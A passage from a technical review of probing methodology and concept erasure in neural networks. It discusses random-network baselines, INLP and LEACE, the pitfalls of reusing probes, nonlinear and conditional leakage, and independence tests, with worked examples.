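*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also lists random rotations of the representation. These do not test an unregularised linear probe, because rotating the probe's weights in the same way gives identical scores. They are useful only for testing claims about individual coordinates, such as the claim that one neuron encodes negation.

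A fully random network can be too weak a baseline. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, probed the language model OLMo-2 1B every 1,000 training steps. One probe distinguished sentences that differed in one morally loaded word, such as "betrayed" instead of "greeted". Its accuracy, averaged over the layers, rose from 58.6% before training to 94.2% at step 4,000. But a classifier using only word counts reached 86%. A checkpoint with 80% accuracy would therefore far exceed the untrained network but still fall below the word-count classifier.

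Reblitz-Richardson also built pairs in which the moral difference depends on context, such as lying to protect someone and lying to humiliate them. The probe was trained on three types of sentence and tested on a fourth that shared almost none of the contrasting words. Its accuracy was 55% at step 0, rose mainly between steps 2,000 and 9,000, and reached 83% by step 36,000, compared with about 60% for word counts. This is better evidence of learning, because neither the untrained network nor word counts produced a comparable score.

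A comparison between pretrained and untrained networks also needs to be fair. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) pairs each pretrained network with a "random-init twin" of the same architecture and probes both identically. When it trains the whole networks instead of only probing them, it gives the twin a higher learning rate, because a shared rate would under-train the twin and exaggerate the benefit of pretraining.

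### Properties that the task did not require

Networks can encode concepts that their training task does not require. Ravichander and colleagues recovered tense from networks trained only on past-tense sentences, and compared these networks with others trained on the same number of ordinary sentence pairs. For one LSTM, the probe's accuracy was 82.8% after training on the past tense alone and 82.9% after training on varied tenses. In networks trained only on sentences with singular subjects, probes recovered the subject's number with 76 to 80% accuracy. In those trained only on sentences with singular objects, probes recovered the object's number with 72 to 75% accuracy.

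Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues started the training from random word vectors, accuracy for tense fell to between 61 and 63% in the networks trained on past-tense sentences. As in Conneau and colleagues' work, the target verbs in the probe's test data did not occur in its training data. With pretrained vectors, the probe can generalise to unseen past-tense verbs because their vectors resemble those of the past-tense verbs it was trained on. Random vectors lack this similarity. Other words in the sentence probably explain part of the remaining accuracy above 50%.

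They also built an artificial task with strings of the letters a, b and c. An LSTM had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, which was always a or b. In one version, they inserted a c at a random position after the first letter in half of the strings, so it was irrelevant to the answer. A probe could still detect the c well above chance. Shrinking the LSTM lowered the probe's accuracy but not the LSTM's accuracy on the task, which suggests that spare capacity helps preserve irrelevant information.

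Ravichander and colleagues conclude that networks learn to encode such properties incidentally. "Learn" may be too strong a word for the letter c, since an untrained LSTM might pass on information about it just as well.

### Separating what the model learned from what the probe learned

Re-randomizing a network's weights removes what it learned but also changes how it transmits its input. In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) instead keep the trained network and change what the probe must predict.

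One study trained a language model on programs that steer a robot around an 8 × 8 grid. Each training text contained the initial grid, the final grid and the program, but not the states in between. A probe had to predict the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced a rock in those intermediate states from the model's vectors. The probe might succeed because the model tracks the robot, or because the vectors preserve the program's text and the probe itself learns to execute the program.

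The rules of the grid world affect the probe's accuracy along three causal paths: through the text that trains the language model, through the labels that train the probe, and through the labels that test it. Only the first path concerns what the model learned. Let acc(*A*, *B*) be the accuracy when the model trained under rules *A* and the probe trains and is tested under rules *B*. If *M* is the real set of rules and *M*′ an alternative, the model's contribution is

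acc(*M*, *M*) − acc(*M*′, *M*).

Measuring this directly would require retraining the language model under *M*′. Jin and Rinard instead measure

acc(*M*, *M*) − acc(*M*, *M*′),

which requires only a second probe with different labels. If acc(*M*, *M*′) is at least as high as acc(*M*′, *M*), the second difference cannot exceed the first, so it is a conservative estimate of the model's contribution. They also require that *M*′ be no harder than *M* when the model and the probe both use the same rules.

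In the alternative rules, the command to turn right makes the robot turn left, the command to turn left moves it forward, and the command to move turns it right. Before training, the command names are arbitrary to the model, so neither set of rules should be easier. For the same reason, acc(*M*, *M*′) and acc(*M*′, *M*) should be equal.

Probes with one and two hidden layers were about 48% and 51% accurate on states reached after the same number of actions as the training programs contained. The model's contribution, measured by subtracting the accuracy under the alternative rules, was about 12 and 15 points. On states reached after fewer or more actions, the raw accuracies were higher, at about 52% and 58%, but the model's measured contribution was only about 4 and 7 points.

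A difference of zero would not show that the model learned nothing. When Jin and Rinard swapped only left and right, the differences scattered around zero, because the robot's new path was usually a mirror image of the original and the labels were very similar. The method also needs a plausible alternative set of rules, which many concepts lack. As Jin and Rinard point out, it is unclear what text would look like in a world where "dog" is an adverb.

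### Sentiment and negation in Gemma 3 1B

Comparing layers takes less compute than retraining or randomising a network. In *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, Leung (2026) trained linear probes on every layer of the language model Gemma 3 1B. The first concept was whether an adjective was positive or negative. The probe at layer 0, the embedding layer, classified all 48 held-out prompts correctly, before the network had combined any words. The test adjectives did not occur in the training prompts, but words such as "glorious" and "wonderful" have similar embeddings.

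The second concept was the sentiment of the whole phrase, which negation reverses, so "not terrible" counts as positive. Accuracy on 64 held-out prompts was 50% at layer 0, then 59%, 64%, 56%, 73%, 88%, 97% and 98% at layers 1 to 7, and 100% at layer 8.

With 64 prompts, the standard error at chance is about six percentage points. The first three values after layer 0 are therefore weak evidence of a rise, but the 73% at layer 4 is almost four standard errors above chance. A perfect score on 64 prompts is also compatible with a true accuracy of about 95%. Because the prompts share templates, the real uncertainty is probably larger.

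The 50% at layer 0 follows from the LEACE theorem. Let *p* be +1 for a positive adjective and −1 for a negative one, and let *n* be +1 without negation and −1 with it. The phrase is positive when *p* and *n* have the same sign, like *u* and *c* in the earlier four-cluster example. Leung averaged the vectors over the prompt, so at layer 0 the adjective and the negation add separate contributions, and the two classes have the same average vector. A probe with a hidden layer could probably still recover the label.

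The rise over the next layers shows that the network made the label linearly decodable, but training may not have been responsible. Many networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The sum ReLU(*p* + *n*) + ReLU(−*p* − *n*) is 2 for positive phrases and 0 for negative ones, and a wide random layer can contain units that approximate both terms. A useful control would therefore keep Gemma's trained embeddings and randomise its layers. Reblitz-Richardson's 55% at step 0 suggests that random layers alone would not produce a perfect score, although the embeddings in that network were random too.

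### Decodable concepts and computed concepts

Whether sentiment is present at layer 0 depends on what "present" means. Under one definition, a concept is present wherever a probe can decode it. This is the right standard for privacy and fairness, because anyone who obtains the vectors and some labelled examples can train the same probe, regardless of how the information got into the vectors.

The drawback of this standard is that almost every concept counts as present. An untrained transformer's vectors determine every property that the text determines, and a sufficiently flexible probe with enough data could learn any of them. Requiring a linear probe helps only partly, since a linear probe can detect negation words in a sum of random vectors. Kumar and colleagues' causal definition doesn't rule out untrained networks either, because adding "never" to a sentence changes that sum, which makes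 the random coordinates concept-causal.

The alternative is to call a concept absent unless the network computed it, or at least got better at encoding it through training. This is the right standard for claims about what a network learned, so *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* focuses on how much the trained network outperforms randomised ones. But the paper also warns against concluding that BERT's other layers lack part-of-speech information, since much of it is already in the token embeddings.

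A network can also use information that it did not have to compute. In reservoir computing, which Zhang and Bowman cite as a precedent for their experiment, engineers leave a random network untrained and train only a classifier on its output, so every answer depends on features that training did not create.

Hermann and Lampinen found something similar in ordinary training. When two visual features predicted the label equally well, the trained network favoured the one that had been easier to decode before training. It favoured colour over shape, and shape over texture. Subtracting the untrained network's score would therefore discount the features the trained network is most likely to use.

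For concept removal, decodability is the more relevant standard. An edit that lowered a probe's accuracy on BERT to its accuracy on a randomised BERT would cancel the measured benefit of training, but anyone with labelled examples could still predict the concept better than chance.

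## What an existing probe outputs after the concept is removed

After a removal method has edited the vectors, a researcher can either train a new probe on them or reuse one trained on the originals. A new probe that can't detect the concept predicts its base rate in the training data. A reused probe keeps its old boundary, so its output depends on where the edit has moved the vectors relative to that boundary. The network's later layers also keep their old weights when they receive edited vectors without further training.

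### Projecting out the probe's own weights

INLP starts by training a linear probe with weights *w* and deleting the direction of *w* from every vector:

*h*′ = *h* − *w*(*w* · *h*)/(*w* · *w*).

The old probe's score on the edited vector is

*w* · *h*′ + *b* = *w* · *h* − (*w* · *w*)(*w* · *h*)/(*w* · *w*) + *b* = *b*.

Every input therefore gets the same probability, 1/(1 + e^(−*b*)), and the AUROC is exactly 0.5. This result doesn't depend on the data, so it holds even if a new probe could still predict the concept perfectly from other directions. This is why *Null It Out* (2020), which introduced INLP, trains a new probe after each projection until no new probe succeeds. *Shielded Representations* (2023) also retrains after each edit, but with nonlinear classifiers, because several curved surfaces can capture the same attribute.

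The amount of concept information left after the first projection depends on the probe. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) points out that a max-margin boundary depends only on the examples nearest to it. If the remaining examples differ in other directions, a new linear classifier can still separate the classes fairly well.

The constant output can be far from the base rate. Suppose 10% of the hypotheses contain a negation word, *w* · *h* is −2 for those and −8 for the others, and *b* is 5. The original scores are 3 and −3, so the probe is always right. Projection changes every score to 5, so the probe gives every pair a 99.3% probability of negation. Its accuracy is 10%, and its cross-entropy is 4.51, compared with 0.325 for the best constant output.

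The projection moves all vectors to the plane where *w* · *h* = 0, far from any original vector. Replacing *w* · *h* in the projection formula with *w* · (*h* − μ), where μ is the mean vector, avoids this and gives every pair the original average score. In this example the average is −2.4, which corresponds to a probability of 8.3% and an accuracy of 90%.

### LEACE can leave the old scores varying

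LEACE makes the class means equal without changing the overall mean, μ. Any linear probe trained before the erasure, with weights *w* and bias *b*, therefore has the same average score in both classes, *w* · μ + *b*, but its scores on individual examples can still vary.

In the earlier example with two-number vectors, listed in the table, suppose the old probe has weights (0, 1) and *b* = 0, so its score is the second number. Projecting out the probe's weights sets that number to zero, whereas LEACE replaces it with the first number, *a*.

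| Original vector | Concept | Original score | Score after projection | Score after LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | Yes | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | No | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (−1, 0) | Yes | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| (−1, −2) | No | −2 | 0 | −1 |

After LEACE, the probe outputs 73% for half of the examples in each class and 27% for the other half. The edited vectors are completely independent of the concept, so these moderately confident outputs reflect only *a*, which also influenced the probe's score before the edit.

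A least-squares probe, by contrast, scores every example 0 after LEACE. Its weights on this data are (−1, 1), so its score is the second number minus the first. Before LEACE, that score is +1 with the concept and −1 without it. LEACE makes the two numbers equal, so they cancel.

The same happens on any dataset if the probe and LEACE are fitted to the same examples. For a yes-or-no concept, LEACE subtracts a multiple of δ, the difference between the class means, and that multiple is proportional to δᵀΣ⁻¹(*h* − μ). The least-squares probe's weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹δ, so the subtraction removes all variation in its score, leaving the base rate if the labels are 0 and 1. Logistic probes usually have somewhat different weights, so their scores can still vary.

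Projecting out (−1, 1) also reduces this probe's score to 0 but doesn't remove the concept. The four vectors become (1.5, 1.5), (0.5, 0.5), (−0.5, −0.5) and (−1.5, −1.5), and the first and third have the concept. A new linear probe that outputs "yes" only when the first number exceeds 1 classifies three of the four correctly. The old probe gives the same constant output after either edit, although only LEACE has removed the information.

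Retraining also changes the result for main-task classifiers. In the experiment with biographies, *LEACE* reports that retraining the profession classifier after erasure raised its accuracy from 77.3% to 78.1%. Erasure had reduced the gap between men's and women's true positive rates, averaged over professions, from 0.198 to 0.084, but retraining brought it back up to 0.158.

### Why a reused probe can be confidently wrong

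Suppose an edit makes the vectors independent of a concept with base rate π, and the old probe answers "yes" for a share *q* of them. Its expected accuracy is

*q*π + (1 − *q*)(1 − π).

The probe's accuracy is a weighted average of π and 1 − π, the shares of the two classes, so it cannot exceed the majority share but can be far below it. If 10% of examples have the concept, accuracy is 90% when the probe never answers "yes", 50% when it does so half the time and 10% when it always does. A reused probe's score below the majority share is therefore not evidence that the concept is still present.

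A confident output doesn't show that the probe has found the concept, because a linear probe's score keeps growing with distance from the boundary, even where the probe had no training examples. Main-task classifiers can have a related problem. In *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022) remove a concept by deleting the directions that covary most with it, and they warn that a classifier trained on the original vectors may perform worse on the edited ones unless it is retrained.

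Edited vectors often lie outside the natural distribution, as Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural vectors of a class fill a disc of radius *r*, and an edit combines the horizontal coordinate of the rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of the top point. The resulting vector is *r*√2 from the centre, outside the disc. Grant and colleagues also tested three common ways of altering representations, and each produced vectors that diverged from the natural distribution.

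A divergence is called harmless if later layers ignore it and pernicious if it activates pathways that natural inputs do not use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) explains that the two are hard to tell apart in a real network because nobody knows which interventions succeed for the right reason.

Some edits stay much closer to natural vectors. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that its edits to the language model Gemma 3 changed vector lengths by at most 10% and kept the cosine similarity to the originals above 0.99. It concludes that the edited vectors stayed within the natural range. The lengths support this, but the cosine threshold is weak evidence, because 95% of natural pairs had a similarity of at least 0.997.

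### Measuring removal by the probe's output distribution

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, edit BERT's vector for a missing verb, as in "the boy with the keys … the door", where the concept is whether the subject is singular or plural. They check whether the edit worked with a validation probe trained on unedited vectors from separate sentences. They use a separate probe because, after a projection, the probe that produced the edit would give the same output for every vector.

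They call an edit complete if the validation probe outputs the intended distribution. For removal, that is the uniform distribution over the concept's *k* values, and completeness is

*c* = 1 − [*k*/(*k* − 1)] · TV(*P*, uniform).

*P* is the probe's output distribution, and TV is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities. If a yes-or-no probe gives one answer probability *p*, then *c* = 1 − |2*p* − 1|, so *c* is 1 when *p* is 50% and 0 when *p* is 0% or 100%.

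The paper also tests counterfactual edits, which try to change singular to plural or the reverse. The target is a probability of 100% for the new value, and completeness is 1 minus the distance from that target. A second measure, selectivity, is higher the less the edit changes a validation probe's output for another property. That property is whether a nearby noun that isn't the subject is singular or plural.

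The table gives the results for BERT's final layer, where the validation probe was 99.4% accurate on unedited vectors. For each method, it reports the setting that best balanced the two measures. AlterRep uses the same kind of linear classifiers as INLP but pushes vectors across the classifiers' boundaries. The last three methods follow the gradient of a nonlinear probe.

| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity |
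|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Linear removal | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| RLACE | Linear removal | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| AlterRep | Linear counterfactual | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear counterfactual | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| PGD | Nonlinear counterfactual | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| AutoAttack | Nonlinear counterfactual | 0.84 | 0.37 |

A completeness of 0.33 means that, after INLP, the validation probe still gave one of the two values a probability of about 83% on average. AlterRep had the best balance in layers 10 to 12, and the nonlinear edits had the best balance in layers 1 to 9. Canby and colleagues did not test nonlinear removal, so we can't tell from the table whether it would do better than INLP and RLACE.

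They suspect that removal scores badly because of distribution shift in the validation probe. Every sentence with a singular subject has a plural counterpart, so a counterfactual edit can target vectors like those that real sentences produce. But no English sentence has a subject without a number, so the probe has never received a vector like the one removal should produce.

INLP and RLACE may instead have left information behind. The completeness score cannot distinguish these two explanations, because it measures how confident the probe is, not whether its answers match the original labels. In the two-number example, the probe with weights (0, 1) has a completeness of only 0.54 after LEACE, although no information remains. Comparing the validation probe's answers with the sentences' true labels would help. If the confident answers were usually right, the edit must have left information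 behind.

Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, apply the same measures to the larger model Llama-3-8B and Pythia-70M. They make counterfactual edits using the network's own output layer instead of training a probe. For the choice between "is" and "are", this layer already acts as a linear probe whose weights are the difference between the two words' output weights. Their edits balanced completeness and selectivity better than earlier methods did, but this framework also depends on validation probes never trained on edited vectors.

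### Uniform distribution or base rate

In Canby and colleagues' test set, 69.8% of the subjects were singular. A new probe trained on vectors without any signal would learn this share and output a 69.8% probability of singular for every sentence. Its completeness would be only 0.60, even though the vectors contained no signal.

Canby and colleagues accept the base rate as the target accuracy for a new probe. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), for example, reports that three kinds of newly trained probe predicted gender with 54.3 to 56.8% accuracy after its edit of biographies, and compares this with the majority share of 53.7%.

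Canby and colleagues argue that the target output for a reused probe should be uniform. They want the validation probe to indicate which value the network's representation encodes, whether or not that value is correct. If the representation favours neither value, the probe should give each 50%. Neither the frozen network nor the probe can learn the base rate from the edited vectors.

A reused probe has already learned the base rate of each label from the original vectors. Canby and colleagues kept the natural label frequencies in the validation probes' training data, so the probes could learn that singular subjects are more common. The network may also have learned this from ordinary text, in which case it would normally favour "singular" when it has no evidence of the subject's number.

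A reused probe is not guaranteed to output either target distribution. The least-squares probe outputs the base rate after LEACE, but the linear probe in the negation example outputs 99.3% after projection. Training the validation probe on equal numbers of singular and plural subjects would make the two targets the same, but it would not prevent distribution shift.

Using 50% as the target instead of the base rate does not explain INLP's low score. After INLP, the probe's outputs were on average about 33 percentage points from 50%. The base rate is about 20 points from 50%, so the outputs must have been on average at least about 13 points from the base rate.

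### Scoring a probe on a different concept

Researchers can also test a reused probe on unedited vectors with the labels of another concept. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (*From Isolation to Entanglement*, 2025) did this with artificial sentences that varied in voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They trained a separate probe for each value, such as "science" or "past tense", on vectors from the language models Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and scored every probe on the labels for every value.

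The probes were almost perfect on their own labels and at chance on unrelated concepts. For independent labels, the expected accuracy is again *q*π + (1 − *q*)(1 − π), which can differ from the accuracy of always giving the more common answer. If the four domains are equally common, a perfect science probe answers "yes" for a quarter of the sentences. Its expected accuracy is 50% on past tense, which applies to half of the sentences. On positive sentiment, which applies to a third, its expected accuracy is 58.3%, compared with 66.7% for always answering "no".

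Accuracy was below chance when a probe for one value of a concept was tested against labels for a rival value of the same concept. A sentence about science cannot also be about fantasy, so a perfect science probe tested against "fantasy" labels is wrong on every science sentence and every fantasy sentence. It is right only on the other two domains, so its accuracy is 33.3% if half of the test sentences are fantasy and the rest are divided equally among science and those two domains. A perfect sentiment probe has 25% accuracy if half of the sentences have the rival sentiment and a quarter have each of the other two. With only two tenses, a perfect tense probe has 0% accuracy.

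These low scores arise because the labels exclude each other, so they don't indicate that the second value is absent. Scores at chance don't indicate absence either. The science probe scores 50% on past tense, even though another probe detects tense almost perfectly from the same vectors.

Mueller and colleagues also used probes trained on unedited vectors to measure the effects of steering, which changes a feature inside the network to strengthen a concept in its output. Steering one concept often changed the probes' outputs for unrelated concepts. They argue that the probes did not cause these changes, because the probes scored at chance when tested on unrelated concepts. But that test used unedited vectors, whereas the steering experiment set features to five times their highest natural activation. Some of the apparent side effects could therefore come from probes responding unpredictably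 to vectors unlike any in their training data.

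## Why a probe at chance does not prove removal

A newly trained probe can score at chance because an edit removed the concept, or because the probe could not find what was left. The score is good evidence of removal only if the probe would probably have scored higher had the concept survived. Researchers have repeatedly used a new probe, more data or a second label to recover concepts from vectors on which an earlier probe scored at chance.

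### An adversary that fails during training

Elazar and Goldberg documented an early case in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018). They trained networks on tweets for tasks such as predicting sentiment or detecting mentions of other users, and tried to keep the author's race, gender or age out of the representation. They used adversarial training, in which a small classifier, the adversary, learns to predict the attribute from the representation while the network learns to make it fail. The classes were balanced, so chance was 50%.

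By the end of training, the adversaries' held-out accuracy was 50 to 54%. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the networks and trained new classifiers on the same vectors. These classifiers reached 56 to 63%. The gap was widest for race in a network that detected mentions, where the adversary reached about 54% and the new classifier about 63%.

A toy model shows how an adversary can fail while the information stays in the representation. The representation is a single number, *a* for examples with the concept and −*a* for the rest, and the adversary multiplies it by a weight *w*. The adversary does well when *aw* is large, so it changes *w* in proportion to *a*, while the network, which is trained against it, changes *a* in proportion to −*w*. As a result, the pair (*a*, *w*) circles around (0, 0). The adversary is right on every example when *a* and *w* have the same sign and wrong on every example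 when their signs differ, so its accuracy averages 50% over a full circle. But *a* is almost never zero, so a new classifier trained on the frozen representation is right every time.

The adversary's score, like those of the reused probes in the previous section, depends on how its weights happen to match the current vectors. Later studies therefore usually train a new probe after the edit, as Avitan and colleagues do, following Elazar and Goldberg's procedure. This solves that problem, but researchers must still choose which probe to train and on what data.

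### Three scores after the same edit

He et al. show how much the choice of probe matters. They used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes such as "smiling" and "wearing lipstick". They chose 85 pairs of attributes, using one in each pair as the main task and the other as the concept. Four image networks turned each photograph into a vector of 768 numbers. After removing the concept with LEACE, they measured how well three probes could still detect it. The ranges cover the four networks' averages over all pairs.

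| Probe | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | The photographs used to fit LEACE and the probe | 0.5 exactly |
| Linear | Photographs of other people | 0.538–0.554 |
| Small neural network | Photographs of other people | 0.863–0.903 |

The first score follows from the LEACE theorem, because the probe was trained and tested on the data used to fit LEACE. The score would have been 0.5 for any concept, any network and any amount of remaining nonlinear information. It confirms that the software works, but it doesn't provide evidence about new photographs or other probes.

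Sampling error can explain the second score. LEACE removes the difference between the class means that it measures in a finite sample, which is slightly off. After whitening, when every direction has a variance of about 1, the error in each direction has a variance of about 1/(*n*π(1 − π)), where *n* is the number of photographs and π is the concept's base rate. Removing the measured difference leaves the errors in the other *d* − 1 directions. If the classes are normally distributed, a linear score that points along this remainder has an AUROC of

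Φ(√((*d* − 1) / (2*n*π(1 − π)))),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. From the way He and colleagues split their data, each LEACE fit used roughly 93,000 photographs. For a balanced concept, the formula then gives 0.551. They treat it as a rough upper reference, because a real probe must also estimate the direction of the remainder from its own data.

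The third score shows that most of the information was never encoded linearly. These vectors would have passed a linear audit, even though a neural network with two hidden layers could correctly rank a random pair of photographs almost nine times in ten.

Avitan and colleagues found a similar gap in text. Across 39 combinations of 13 language models and three concepts, a small neural network still scored about 19 percentage points above the majority share on average after LEACE, and it fell to chance in only five. Linear methods were enough to remove sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, but not gender.

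### Information that appears only with a second label

A more powerful probe does not always help. Suppose the concept label *Z* and the main-task label *W* are independent and each is 1 in half of the examples. Let the representation be a single number *x*, the exclusive-or of *Z* and *W*, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1.

| *W* | *Z* | *x* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
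| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Like *u* in the earlier example with negation and contradiction, *x* is independent of the concept, so no probe that receives only *x* can beat chance. But *x* and *W* together determine *Z*, which equals *x* when *W* is 0 and 1 − *x* when *W* is 1. The mutual information between *x* and *Z* is zero without *W* and one bit once *W* is known.

He and colleagues use this example to explain conditional leakage, which is information about the concept that remains among examples with the same main-task label, *W*. To measure it, they compare only pairs of examples that share a value of *W*. They compute the concept's AUROC for each value, then average the two results, weighted by the number of pairs in each group. They also give the attacking probe *W* as an extra input.

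Even with *W* as an input, a linear probe fails on the exclusive-or example. Its score changes with *x* in the same direction in both groups, so if it ranks every pair correctly when *W* is 0, it ranks every pair wrongly when *W* is 1. The AUROCs for the two groups are then 1 and 0, which average 0.5. A neural network can avoid this by reversing the direction when *W* changes, and so can a separate linear probe for each group. He and colleagues therefore advise auditors to report the AUROC for each group as well as the average.

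The example hides the concept completely only because *x* reveals nothing about *W*. If the representation also contained *W*, an ordinary nonlinear probe could combine the two numbers, as in the earlier example with four clusters. Networks usually encode their main task, so a nonlinear probe can often find conditional leakage without being given the main-task label. This seems to have happened on CelebA. Among photographs with the same main-task label, the AUROC after LEACE was 0.860 to 0.900, almost the same as without the extra label. LEACE preserved 91.5% to 97.3% of the original margin above 0.5. For most of these pairs, using a nonlinear probe mattered far more than conditioning on the main task.

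### Chest tubes among patients with the same diagnosis

Conditioning mattered more for the chest radiographs, where the concept (a chest tube) and the main task (diagnosing pneumothorax) are strongly associated. After LEACE, the linear probe again scored exactly 0.5 on the fitting data. The best attack on new patients without the diagnosis had an AUROC of 0.804. This is well above 0.5 but below the label-only level of 0.886, so an auditor could attribute the whole score to the diagnosis.

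LEACE had not removed all the information about chest tubes. When He and colleagues gave the attacker the diagnosis and compared only patients who shared it, the AUROC for chest tubes was 0.771 (95% confidence interval 0.744 to 0.797), down from 0.870 before LEACE. To estimate how high the score could get by chance, they shuffled the tube labels among patients with the same diagnosis in the attacker's training data, and set the threshold for leakage at about 0.578.

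An attack can fall below the label-only level and still detect tubes, because the overall AUROC compares every image with a tube to every image without one, and only 20% of these pairs have the same diagnosis. In 78% of the pairs, only the image with the tube shows pneumothorax, so the diagnosis alone ranks them correctly. An attack that ranks 77% of the same-diagnosis pairs and 81% of the others correctly has an overall AUROC of only 0.80, although it can detect tubes when the diagnosis doesn't help.

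The evidence comes from one hospital and one pair of labels. Each test set contained only 34 images with a tube but no pneumothorax, and He and colleagues explored the data before fixing their hypotheses. These limitations are unlikely to reverse the finding, because the interval is far from the threshold, but the exact size of the leak is uncertain.

Some leakage of this kind is unavoidable if LEACE leaves a usable linear signal for the diagnosis. Suppose a linear score has the average *g*₁ for patients with pneumothorax and *g*₀ for patients without it, regardless of whether they have a tube. With π₁ and π₀ as the shares of pneumothorax among images with and without a tube, the average score is *g*₀ + π₁(*g*₁ − *g*₀) with a tube and *g*₀ + π₀(*g*₁ − *g*₀) without one. The difference is

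(π₁ − π₀)(*g*₁ − *g*₀) = 0.771 (*g*₁ − *g*₀).

LEACE makes this difference zero, so *g*₁ and *g*₀ must be equal, and the score does not separate the diagnoses on average. So if a linear score still separates the diagnoses, its average among patients with the same diagnosis must depend on the tube.

He and colleagues prove a corresponding result for complete independence. If the concept and main-task labels are associated, vectors that are independent of the concept but still carry information about the main task must reveal something about the concept once the main-task label is known. An edit can therefore leave every ordinary probe at chance while the vectors still leak information about the concept to anyone who knows the main-task label.

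To separate this effect from sampling error, they fitted LEACE directly on the vectors to be released. A logistic attacker given the diagnosis still had AUROCs of 0.564 on cases without pneumothorax and 0.530 on cases with it. The unavoidable linear leakage is therefore fairly small here, and most of the leakage behind the 0.771 is nonlinear.

An edit can add information about the concept while equalising the means. Post-hoc orthogonalisation, a method proposed for medical images, uses regression to estimate the attribute's effect on the vectors, then subtracts that effect from each vector according to the example's label. Suppose the representation is 1 for pneumothorax and 0 otherwise, so it contains nothing about tubes beyond the diagnosis. The average is 0.771 higher with a tube than without one, so the method subtracts 0.771 from every image with a tube. The values become 0.229 for pneumothorax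 with a tube, 1 for pneumothorax without one, −0.771 for a tube alone and 0 for neither. Images with and without a tube now have the same mean, and a logistic probe for tubes outputs a constant. But the four values are all different, so anyone can tell from an image's value whether it has a tube.

The radiographs showed the same effect, but it was smaller. Orthogonalisation raised a neural attacker's AUROC among patients with the same diagnosis from 0.803–0.877 to 0.880–0.946 across three image networks.

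### Using several kinds of probe

Researchers who remove nonlinear information cannot rely on a theorem like LEACE's, because their methods optimise approximate objectives on finite data. They have to show by testing that the concept is gone, and recent papers do this in different ways.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* trains an encoder to produce output independent of the concept, and a decoder to reconstruct the original vector from that output and the concept label. Its appendix reports tests of the edited vectors with three kinds of nonlinear probe. For two collections of tweets, the concept is race, inferred from dialect, and the main task is detecting mentions or sentiment.

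| Probe for race | Mention data | Sentiment data |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network with four layers | 52.9% | 64.1% |
| Support vector machine | 56.0% | 63.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 57.3% | 62.4% |
| Majority share | 50.1% | 63.1% |

The nearest-neighbour probe, which classifies a vector by the labels of the most similar training vectors, was the best of the three on the mention data and the worst on the sentiment data. An auditor using only the neural network would have estimated the leak in the mention data at 2.8 points instead of 7.2.

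The paper's main probe is a larger neural network. The researchers train it three times from different starting weights and report the highest accuracy, which protects against a failed training run. But they also train the eraser with five random seeds and report the one that best combines high main-task accuracy with low leakage. That selection favours edits on which the probe happened to perform poorly.

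*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) likewise reports the highest accuracy among several nonlinear probes. Even after the best earlier erasure method was applied, this accuracy was 8 to 12 points above the majority share in ordinary BERT vectors, and 12 to 14 points above it when BERT was fine-tuned on the main task.

In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) used KRaM, an earlier nonlinear method, to remove gender from BERT's vectors for biographies. Their probe's accuracy was then only 2.9 points above the majority share. In Akbari and colleagues' comparison, which also included KRaM, no earlier method came closer than 8 points on biographies. The two groups may have configured KRaM differently, so their probes may not explain the whole gap. Still, a method that brings a probe within three points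 of chance in one evaluation may not do so in another.

Akbari and colleagues' method, Obliviator, repeats its edit until probe accuracy is close to the majority share. A final score near chance is therefore partly a result of the stopping rule, so tests by other groups are more informative. Avitan and colleagues found that probe accuracy after Obliviator was at chance in 13 of 39 language-model settings and, on average, about four points above chance. However, they considered only edits that barely reduced accuracy on other concepts, so Obliviator could not always run as long as its designers intended.

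### Testing for independence directly

Another approach is to test directly, without a probe, whether the vectors and the labels are statistically independent. Both Obliviator and *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* use the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). HSIC adds up the squared covariances between many nonlinear functions of the vector and of the label. With a suitable choice of functions, its true value is zero only if the vectors and labels are independent.

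The estimate from a finite sample is never exactly zero, so *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* compares it with the values from 500 shuffles of the labels. The researchers repeated this permutation test on 20 separate subsamples of held-out tweets. The table shows how many of the 20 tests rejected independence at the 5% level.

| Vectors | 1,000 tweets | 2,000 tweets | 5,000 tweets |
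|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited, either dataset | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Edited, mention data | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Edited, sentiment data | 0 | 4 | 10 |

If the vectors were independent of race, about one test in 20 would reject independence by chance at any sample size, and four or more in 20 would do so less than 2% of the time. The vectors in both datasets therefore still contained information about race. A researcher who stopped at 1,000 tweets would have found no evidence of it.

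The same results show that the edit removed a great deal of the information about race. A thousand tweets were always enough to detect race in the unedited vectors, and the edit reduced HSIC by a factor of at least 84 on the mention data and at least 67 on the sentiment data.

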